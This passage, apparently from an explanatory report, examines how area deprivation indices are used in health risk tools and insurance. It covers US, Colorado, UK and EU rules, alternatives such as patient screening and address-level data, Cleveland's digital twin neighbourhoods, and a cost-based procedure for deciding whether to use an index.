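
### Premiums and rating areas

Insurers that sell to individuals and small employers may vary premiums only by the number of family members covered, age, tobacco use and rating area. States define rating areas, usually from counties, metropolitan areas or the first three digits of ZIP codes. Colorado, for example, has nine. Federal instructions allow premium differences between areas to reflect the local cost of care but not the health of residents.

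A 50-year-old whose premium is $700 a month before the area factor would pay $735 in an area with a factor of 1.05 and $665 in one with a factor of 0.95. The SDI of her ZIP code does not affect her premium, and her insurer may not use a commercial risk score to charge her more than her neighbour. Section 1557 does not prohibit area pricing, because its ban on discrimination applies "except as provided in title I" of the Affordable Care Act, which contains the rating rules.

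These limits don't cover large employers' plans, life insurance or disability insurance. They also apply only to pricing, so an insurer could still use neighbourhood data to decide whose claims to investigate or which treatment to approve. Section 1557 applies to those decisions if the insurer receives federal money. A 2023 Medicare rule also requires private Medicare Advantage plans to judge whether care is necessary from the individual's circumstances, so a plan can't refuse care on an area score alone.

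### Colorado's rules on external data

Colorado has gone further than the federal government. A 2021 state law, SB 21-169, restricts insurers' use of outside data about consumers, and its definition names "locations" along with credit scores, home ownership, purchasing habits and court records. It applies to marketing, pricing, claims and decisions about care. Use of such data is unfair discrimination if all three of these are true:

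- the data correlate with race or another protected trait;
- their use has a disproportionately negative outcome for that group;
- that outcome exceeds the data's reasonable correlation with the insurance practice itself, such as the insurer's losses.

An insurer might review claims more strictly in deprived ZIP codes. If those ZIP codes have more Black residents, and the insurer refuses more of their claims as a result, it would have to show that the gap in refusals matches a real difference in improper claims.

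The state's Division of Insurance is applying the law in stages, by type of insurance. Its first regulation, in November 2023, covered only life insurers. An amended version, in force since 15 October 2025, added private car insurers and health benefit plans. Health insurers that use outside data must now keep an inventory of the data and models, make senior managers responsible for them, and document how they test for racial discrimination and address it. Insurers can choose which test to use.

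The division drafted a specific test for life insurers in September 2023. Insurers would estimate each applicant's race from their name and address, then compare approval rates by race after adjusting for factors such as age and tobacco use. If they found a statistically significant gap of five percentage points or more, they would have to examine each outside variable. The test would rely on the same link between address and race that makes location data a concern.

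### Britain and the European Union

The Equality Act 2010, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, protects nine characteristics, including race, sex, age and disability but not poverty. A patient can't sue under it just because QRISK treats deprived postcodes differently, but she can if the use of postcodes puts her ethnic group at a particular disadvantage and isn't a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. This resembles disparate impact in US law, except that she can take the claim to court herself. The Act also contains a duty for public bodies to consider socioeconomic inequality in strategic decisions. It has applied in Scotland since 2018 and in Wales since 2021, but governments between 2010 and 2024 chose not to bring it into force in England.

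European Union law also covers indirect racial discrimination. In the leading case, *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put meters six or seven metres up on poles in a mostly Roma district, where it said tampering was common, but less than two metres up elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice held that this could be discrimination on the ground of ethnic origin, even against a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma. An insurer or hospital that treated everyone in such a district worse would face a similar claim.

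The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives extra protection to data about health and ethnic origin. It also restricts decisions that seriously affect a person if no human is meaningfully involved. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a company producing a credit score was itself making such a decision if lenders relied heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells health scores. Britain loosened its version of this restriction in 2025 but kept tighter limits for decisions that use health data.

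The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including pricing health insurance, triaging emergency patients and deciding who gets public health care. AI in medical devices that need outside approval is also high-risk. Developers of these systems will have to manage risks, check their data for bias and allow for human oversight. They may process data on ethnicity where that is strictly necessary to detect bias. Many American hospitals can't do this because they lack the data. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

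### One tool under each set of rules

Suppose a vendor's tool estimates each patient's chance of an unplanned hospital stay from age, past admissions and the SDI of the patient's ZIP code. A Colorado hospital buys the tool as part of its certified record software, and its nurses call the patients with the highest scores. A health insurer in the state buys the same scores to decide which claims to review.

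| Who | What they must do in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Colorado hospital | Identify the tool, because age is an input, and make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use |
| Software vendor | Disclose the 31 facts until HTI-5 takes effect, then whatever its contracts require |
| Colorado insurer | Keep the scores out of individual and small-group premiums, document its tests for racial discrimination, and comply with Section 1557 if it receives federal money |
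| English hospital using a postcode version | Consider the effect on protected groups, and justify any particular disadvantage to an ethnic group |
| French hospital using a local version | Assess the privacy risks before it starts, and keep a person meaningfully involved in serious decisions |

The Colorado hospital could meet its duty by checking calibration for each racial group, as UC Davis did, and correcting any gap it finds. It does not have to tell patients about the tool or stop using ZIP codes. Section 1557 applies to the vendor only if the vendor receives federal money, and the hospital can't transfer its responsibility by contract.

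## Ways to redesign the tool

A hospital that finds a fault in its risk tool can replace the neighbourhood index with information about the patient, but this costs more and intrudes further on the patient's privacy. It can also keep using a neighbourhood index but choose it more carefully, or limit what staff may do with it. Some hospitals and cities use the same data to guide changes to the neighbourhood instead of scoring the people who live there.

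### Asking patients

Asking patients about their needs is cheap compared with meeting them. Basu, Berkowitz and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated costs of intervening in health-related social needs detected in primary care*, simulated the cost of finding and meeting patients' needs for food, housing, transport and care coordination. Screening and referral would cost about $5 per patient per month, out of a total of $60, according to Tradeoffs (2023), a health policy news organisation. Existing federal programmes would cover $27 of the total. A clinic with 10,000 patients would spend about $50,000 a month on screening and referral, and $330,000 of the full monthly cost would have no federal funding.

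AAFP's *How Current Prescriptions for Addressing Health-Related Social Needs Fall Short* warns that many community organisations lack the money to help the patients whom clinics refer. This is no reason to prefer an index, because the help costs the same however the clinic finds the patients. Some federal money also goes unclaimed. Healio's *Addressing health-related social needs costs about $60 per patient each month* (2023) reports that 95.6% of people with food insecurity were eligible for federal programmes but only 24% had enrolled.

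For some needs, patients' honest answers are far more informative than their addresses. In the hypothetical clinic of 10,000 patients, 32% of those in the most deprived quarter of areas have too little money for food, compared with 16% elsewhere. If staff asked the short food questions, they would identify 96% of patients with food insecurity and correctly rule it out in 92% of the others.

| Chance that the patient lacks food | Before asking | After a "yes" | After a "no" |
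|---|---|---|---|
| Most deprived quarter of areas | 32% | 85% | 2% |
| Other areas | 16% | 70% | 1% |

The answer changes the estimate by 69 to 83 points, while the address changes it by at most 16. The answer's advantage would be smaller for financial strain, which the short questions detect poorly.

The main weakness of asking patients directly is that many never answer. The health centres that Bensken and colleagues studied had answers from 18% of their patients. Some clinics don't ask, and some patients would rather not tell a nurse that they can't feed their children, especially if they fear she will report them.

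Staff also rarely record needs in a form that software can use. Since 2015, American doctors have been able to enter Z codes, which are diagnosis codes for problems such as poor housing. In *Utilization of Social Determinants Z Codes and Health System Characteristics, 2015-2024*, Billig, Joo and colleagues (2026) found a Z code in fewer than 1% of encounters in a database covering 1,884 hospitals. The rate was 0.33% in the quarter of hospitals with the most Medicaid and uninsured patients, and 0.16% in the quarter with the fewest. Surveys have found needs in 18% to 46% of patients. The surveys count people rather than visits, but that can't explain so large a gap. The team suggests that staff lack time, feel uncomfortable raising the subject and have no financial reason to record it.

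A missing answer therefore doesn't mean "no". If the invented clinic had asked only 18% of its patients, chosen at random, it would have found about 360 of the 2,000 people in need. Software that read every blank as "no need" would be wrong about the other 1,640. Bosch recommends distinguishing a missing answer to a housing question from an answer that the patient has stable housing. The same applies to missing index values. In *A data pipeline for secure extraction and sharing of social determinants*, researchers at Duke University's health system put addresses without an ADI value in a separate "missing" category.

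### Using individual records

A hospital could instead buy data about each patient. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Health Digital Twin Technology Does More than Double Insights* promotes combining clinical data with "individual-level real world data like social drivers of health". Such data can distinguish between neighbours, but the hospital has to tell a company who its patients are, and few patients will know about it or be able to correct a mistake. Commercial files also capture hardships that leave a court record, such as eviction or bankruptcy, better than those that don't, such as skipping meals.

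As a narrower alternative, a clinic could ask a patient's permission to check benefit records for whether she receives food assistance. But if only 24% of people with food insecurity have enrolled in federal programmes, a tool that treated enrolment as the sign of need would miss about three-quarters of them. The records are more useful after a patient has reported a need, because they show whether she could apply for help she doesn't yet receive.

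Clinics should start with the information they already hold. They can check Medicaid status for free without asking patients to disclose anything new, and in the Bronx it identified people in need better than the Social Deprivation Index (SDI) did.

### Using address-level data

Another option is to measure what is near each home. GPS-Health, a database from the University of Maryland Institute for Health Computing, links residential addresses in Maryland to resources and hazards. Iyalomhe, Huang and McCoy (2026), in *Community Resources and Hazards Across the Rural-Urban Continuum*, used it to measure the straight-line distance from 2,070,970 addresses to the nearest of each of nine kinds of feature, including hospitals, pharmacies, shops that accept food assistance, eviction sites and recorded gun violence.

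| Average distance in miles | Urban addresses | Isolated rural addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| Pharmacy | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Shop that accepts food assistance | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Recorded gun violence | 1.2 | 7.0 |

These differences could cancel out in a single score, so that a remote farmhouse and a flat near a shooting both looked average. With separate distances, a clinic can see which problem to ask about. The distances are only a guide, because straight lines don't account for roads and buses. Bosch gives the example of a bus route that passes a clinic but stops running before the last appointment ends.

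Statistical adjustment can also hide how far a patient is from care. Iyalomhe and colleagues report that addresses in larger rural towns were the farthest from a federally funded health centre, at 7.0 miles compared with 5.0 for urban addresses. After adjustment for property values, income, age, disability and race, the same addresses were the closest. A tool for individual patients should use the actual distance.

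Iyalomhe says in the University of Maryland, Baltimore's *New Approach Allows Address-Level Assessments of Marylanders' Proximity to Health Care* (2026) that researchers have long needed to quantify the causes of poor outcomes "down to the household level" and that "in this study, we have it". The study measured distances to health care but not health, so it doesn't yet show that these distances predict illness better than a deprivation index does.

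More precise data also make patients easier to identify. GPS-Health uses public data, so an outsider could calculate the same nine distances for every home in Maryland. If a hospital shared a file with each patient's exact distances but no addresses, the outsider could look for matching homes. Sorting each distance into three bands would leave 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations, with an average of about 105 addresses each. But homes aren't spread evenly across the combinations, so an unusual one might still point to a few farmhouses, and the bands would lose much of the precision. The Cincinnati model has a similar problem, since its scores often describe a single household.

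### Choosing an area index

A developer who keeps an area index needs a reason for choosing that one. Foryciarz and colleagues provide a checklist that covers the index's causal role, geographic level, timing and distribution. They apply it to the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which uses age, sex and two kidney tests to find patients with kidney disease who are most likely to develop kidney failure.

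The equation's developers used data from one region. When researchers later tested it on patients from elsewhere, the inputs were related to kidney failure in much the same way, but the predicted number of cases was sometimes wrong. They attributed this to differences in baseline risk, the level of risk before a patient's own results are considered. If baseline risk is 5% in one region and 7% in another, a patient whose results double her risk has a 10% risk in the first region and a 14% risk in the second, but an equation developed in the first would predict 10% in both. Social conditions might explain part of the difference in baseline risk.

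**Causal role.** The developer first draws a diagram of how social conditions could lead to the illness, then looks for an index that covers the steps the equation does not measure. A simplified diagram for kidney failure looks like this.

```
area income,               access to care,         care received,
segregation,          -->  healthy food,      -->  diet,           -->  kidney
local resources            safe exercise           exercise             failure
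```

Foryciarz and colleagues chose the SDI and the index of concentration at the extremes (ICE), which adds segregation.

**Geographic level.** They chose census tracts over larger areas, but small areas don't suit every measure. The gap between rich and poor residents, for example, shows up only in an area large enough to contain both.

**Timing.** Kidney disease develops slowly, so conditions decades ago may have contributed to it. But the equation predicts how fast existing disease will get worse, which may depend more on current access to care. Indices based on 2020 survey data therefore suit the equation better than they would suit a model of who develops kidney disease. A developer should also check how quickly the index changes.

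**Distribution.** The patients in the team's example tended to live in areas with more affluent white residents and better access to care than the US average, although the two distributions overlapped substantially. Developers need to know this because a model learns little about areas where few of its patients live. If 50 of 10,000 patients live in the most deprived tenth of areas and 5% of them develop kidney failure, the model has two or three cases to learn from.

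PREVENT's use of the SDI does less well on this checklist because it relies on ZIP codes and, in the open-source version as of April 2025, on outdated scores. The equations also include blood pressure, smoking and diabetes, which already account for part of how poverty leads to heart disease.

A developer can work through the checklist with some reading and analysis but no new data. The checklist can rule out a poor choice of index, but it can't show that a good one improves predictions. Foryciarz and colleagues also accept that an area index may be a poor proxy when a person's own circumstances matter most, a problem that choosing a different tract or survey year wouldn't fix.

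### Limiting what the index can do

A hospital can also keep the index and restrict what happens after a high score. Bosch set out one version of this for Medicaid teams in November 2026. Under his proposal, staff would confirm each person's need, patients could correct their information, and a high score would prompt only an offer of help, never a refusal of care or a label for a whole neighbourhood. Bosch co-founded a company that sells social risk data, so he has an interest in health plans continuing to buy it, but his proposal restricts the use of his own industry's product. It is a set of principles and a workflow, not the result of a trial.

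A rule that the index may only add people to a programme, never deny them care, is hard to follow when places are limited. Suppose a programme has 100 places, all filled on clinical grounds, and the index adds 30 patients. Either the programme finds 30 more places or 30 people lose theirs because of someone else's address. The rule works for phone calls and leaflets, which a clinic can easily increase, but not for care that depends on a fixed number of nurses.

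A patient can point out that the clinic has her old address, but she can't correct the index itself, which may describe her area accurately but not her own circumstances. The tool needs a field where she can report those circumstances, and her answer should replace the index in her record.

A doctor can separate out the neighbourhood's effect on a heart-risk estimate by running PREVENT with and without the ZIP code. If both figures fall on the same side of the treatment threshold, the ZIP code makes no difference to the decision. If they fall on opposite sides, such as 7.2% and 8.0%, the decision depends on the ZIP code, and the doctor can repeat the blood pressure reading or ask about the patient's circumstances before prescribing. Running both estimates takes a few seconds with the right software, but two numbers may confuse a patient, and a busy doctor may simply use the higher one.

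Teams also need to check whether the people they flag get help. The invented clinic flagged 2,500 people, of whom 800 were in need. If 35.5% of those 800 wanted help, as among the health-centre patients Cottrell and colleagues studied, 284 would accept an offer. Bosch recommends tracking whether the partner organisation reached each person, whether the help arrived and whether the person achieved the goal they had set. Oregon's Medicaid programme, for instance, can help some members pay rent or get an air conditioner, but members must meet its conditions, so a referral based on address alone may fail.

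### Changing the place

Area data are best suited to decisions about areas, and some of their most practical uses don't score patients at all. In Cleveland, a community group called Environmental Health Watch led hospitals and the city's health department in linking housing records to health data. *Mapping the Housing-Health Connection* (Walker, 2026) describes the resulting website, where anyone can enter an address and see the building's age, owner, lead risk and any code violations. The first version was hard to use, so the group asked renters what they wanted to see.

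The rating here applies to the building and puts pressure on its owner. In 2019 the city council passed an ordinance that requires landlords to have rental homes certified as lead-safe, and Walker credits the data with helping to win and enforce it. He gives no figures on whether fewer children now have lead poisoning. Kimberly Foreman, who runs Environmental Health Watch, says data and laws are only a starting point. The wider coalition also gives landlords grants to remove lead and has helped families stay elsewhere while the work is done.

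Hospitals can also use area data to decide where to look for untreated illness. Blazel, Perzynski and colleagues (*Neighborhood-Level Disparities in Hypertension Prevalence and Treatment Among Middle-Aged Adults*, 2024) mapped the records of 56,387 adults in and around Cleveland. High blood pressure affected 50.7% of adults in the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods and 25.5% in the least deprived fifth, and 61.3% and 64.5% of those affected, respectively, were on treatment (*Prevalence of HTN Increases With Neighborhood Disadvantage*). Jarrod Dalton, who led the team, told Healio that Cleveland Clinic was starting outreach programmes in the neighbourhoods the study had identified (*Neighborhood disadvantage linked to high rate of hypertension, low rate of treatment*, 2024).

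Those figures suggest that better access to treatment would solve only a small part of the problem. Of every 100 adults in the most deprived neighbourhoods, about 20 have untreated high blood pressure, compared with 9 in the least deprived. Raising the treatment rate to 64.5% would reduce the 20 to 18. Lowering the prevalence of high blood pressure to that of the least deprived neighbourhoods would reduce the 20 to 10, even with no change in treatment. The records count only diagnosed cases, so the true numbers are probably higher.

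New clinics and transport need the same kind of check. Iyalomhe and colleagues cite a Wisconsin study in which living closer to health facilities led people to use them more, but the gains shrank after the first one or two extra sites. Distance data could therefore help a health department choose a town with no clinic nearby over a district that already has three. But changing a place is slow and usually needs money and powers that a hospital doesn't have, and the doctor still has to make the same decision about today's patient.

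### Digital twin neighbourhoods

Cleveland Clinic and MetroHealth, another local health system, are designing digital twin neighbourhoods, which are computer simulations of the people who live in real ones, to try to predict which changes to a place would help before anyone pays for them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded $3.14 million for the work (Cleveland Clinic, *NIH Awards Researchers $3.14 Million Grant to Design Novel Model*, 2023). Dalton, who also led the 2017 Cleveland study of heart risk, and Adam Perzynski of MetroHealth lead the project.

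In HealthITAnalytics' *Can Digital Twin Neighborhoods Help Tackle Health Disparities?*, Dalton explains that the simulation software generates artificial people whose characteristics match those of the real residents as closely as possible. The team uses medical records to build hundreds of models of how illnesses develop over a lifetime, then runs the artificial population through them between 30 and 1,000 times and checks whether the results match what happened to real patients. It can then change something, such as access to medicines or virtual appointments, and see the effect on the artificial residents.

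The records cover more than 70% of the population of Cuyahoga County, which includes Cleveland, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Digital Twin Neighborhoods*. The first planned projects concern depression, new heart services and the effect of moving home. The need is clear from life expectancy, which in 2015 was 23.2 years lower in Cleveland's Woodhill neighbourhood than in Shaker Heights, a mile away.

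Matching past outcomes doesn't show that a twin can predict the effect of a change. Like the tract-only model of the two invented towns, a twin could match the same records whether it assumed that living in a deprived tract adds 1 percentage point of heart risk or 2.2, but it would forecast very different benefits from a clean-up. Medical records alone may not show which assumption is right, so the team would need evidence from experiments such as Philadelphia's trials on vacant land. A twin can also reproduce gaps in the records, including undiagnosed illnesses.

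Residents have raised other worries about harm to real communities, privacy and the choice of neighbourhood measures. *Digital Twin Neighborhoods for Precision Population Health* (Perzynski, Berg and Dalton, 2023) reports these concerns from quarterly sessions that more than 30 people had attended. Participants also asked the team to share data directly with residents and to study assets such as churches and green space as well as problems.

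The project's published work includes these sessions, and members of the team wrote the blood pressure study, but neither compares a simulated change with a real one. The grant runs until the end of 2027, according to NIH's *Digital Twin Neighborhoods for Research on Place-Based Health Inequalities in Mid-Life*. FindATrial's *Digital neighborhood replicas* listed the project as active in June 2026, with "Geographic Patterns" replacing "Place-Based Health Inequalities" in its title.

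### A decision procedure

A developer or hospital can decide whether to use, restrict or drop an index by working through these steps in order.

1. Name the action that follows a high score. If it harms patients even when the score is right, as a higher premium or a refusal of treatment does, drop the index.
2. If the decision is about a place, such as where to send inspectors or open a clinic, use the index. Choose a version with standardised inputs and the smallest areas that give reliable figures.
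3. If the decision is about a person, check what the tool was trained to predict. If the label is cost or another measure of care received, change the label, or leave the index out until someone has checked which patients are sicker.
4. If the tool predicts illness, compare versions with and without the index on local patients, and check calibration in deprived areas. Keep the index only if it corrects a real error, and show the estimate both ways.
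5. If the tool finds people who need help, ask as many patients as possible and let their answers replace the index. Questioning only those in deprived areas misses too many people, as Vest and colleagues found. Places in a programme with limited room should go to people with a confirmed need.
6. For patients who haven't answered, work out whether the index would change what staff do.

The last step needs two figures, the cost C of offering help to someone who doesn't need it and the loss L from missing someone who does. An offer is worthwhile if the chance of need is greater than C / (C + L). The table applies this rule to the invented clinic, using invented costs. The chance of need there is 32% in deprived areas and 16% elsewhere.

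| Offer | C | L | Chance needed | Deprived areas | Other areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | $8 | $100 | 7% | Offer | Offer |
| Home visit | $40 | $150 | 21% | Offer | Don't offer |
| A month's rent | $1,000 | $1,000 | 50% | Ask first | Ask first |

The index changes the clinic's decision only for home visits. The clinic should call everyone, and it should not use an address to decide whose rent to pay.

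In real data, the range of break-even points for which an index matters can be wide or almost non-existent. Among the Medicare Advantage members Brown and colleagues studied, 58% of those in areas flagged by the SDI reported a need, compared with about 42% elsewhere, so the index would affect any offer whose break-even point lies between those figures. At the health centres Cottrell and colleagues studied, the figures were 30.7% and about 28%. Hardly any offer has a break-even point in that range, so a health centre like those could drop the index and lose almost nothing.
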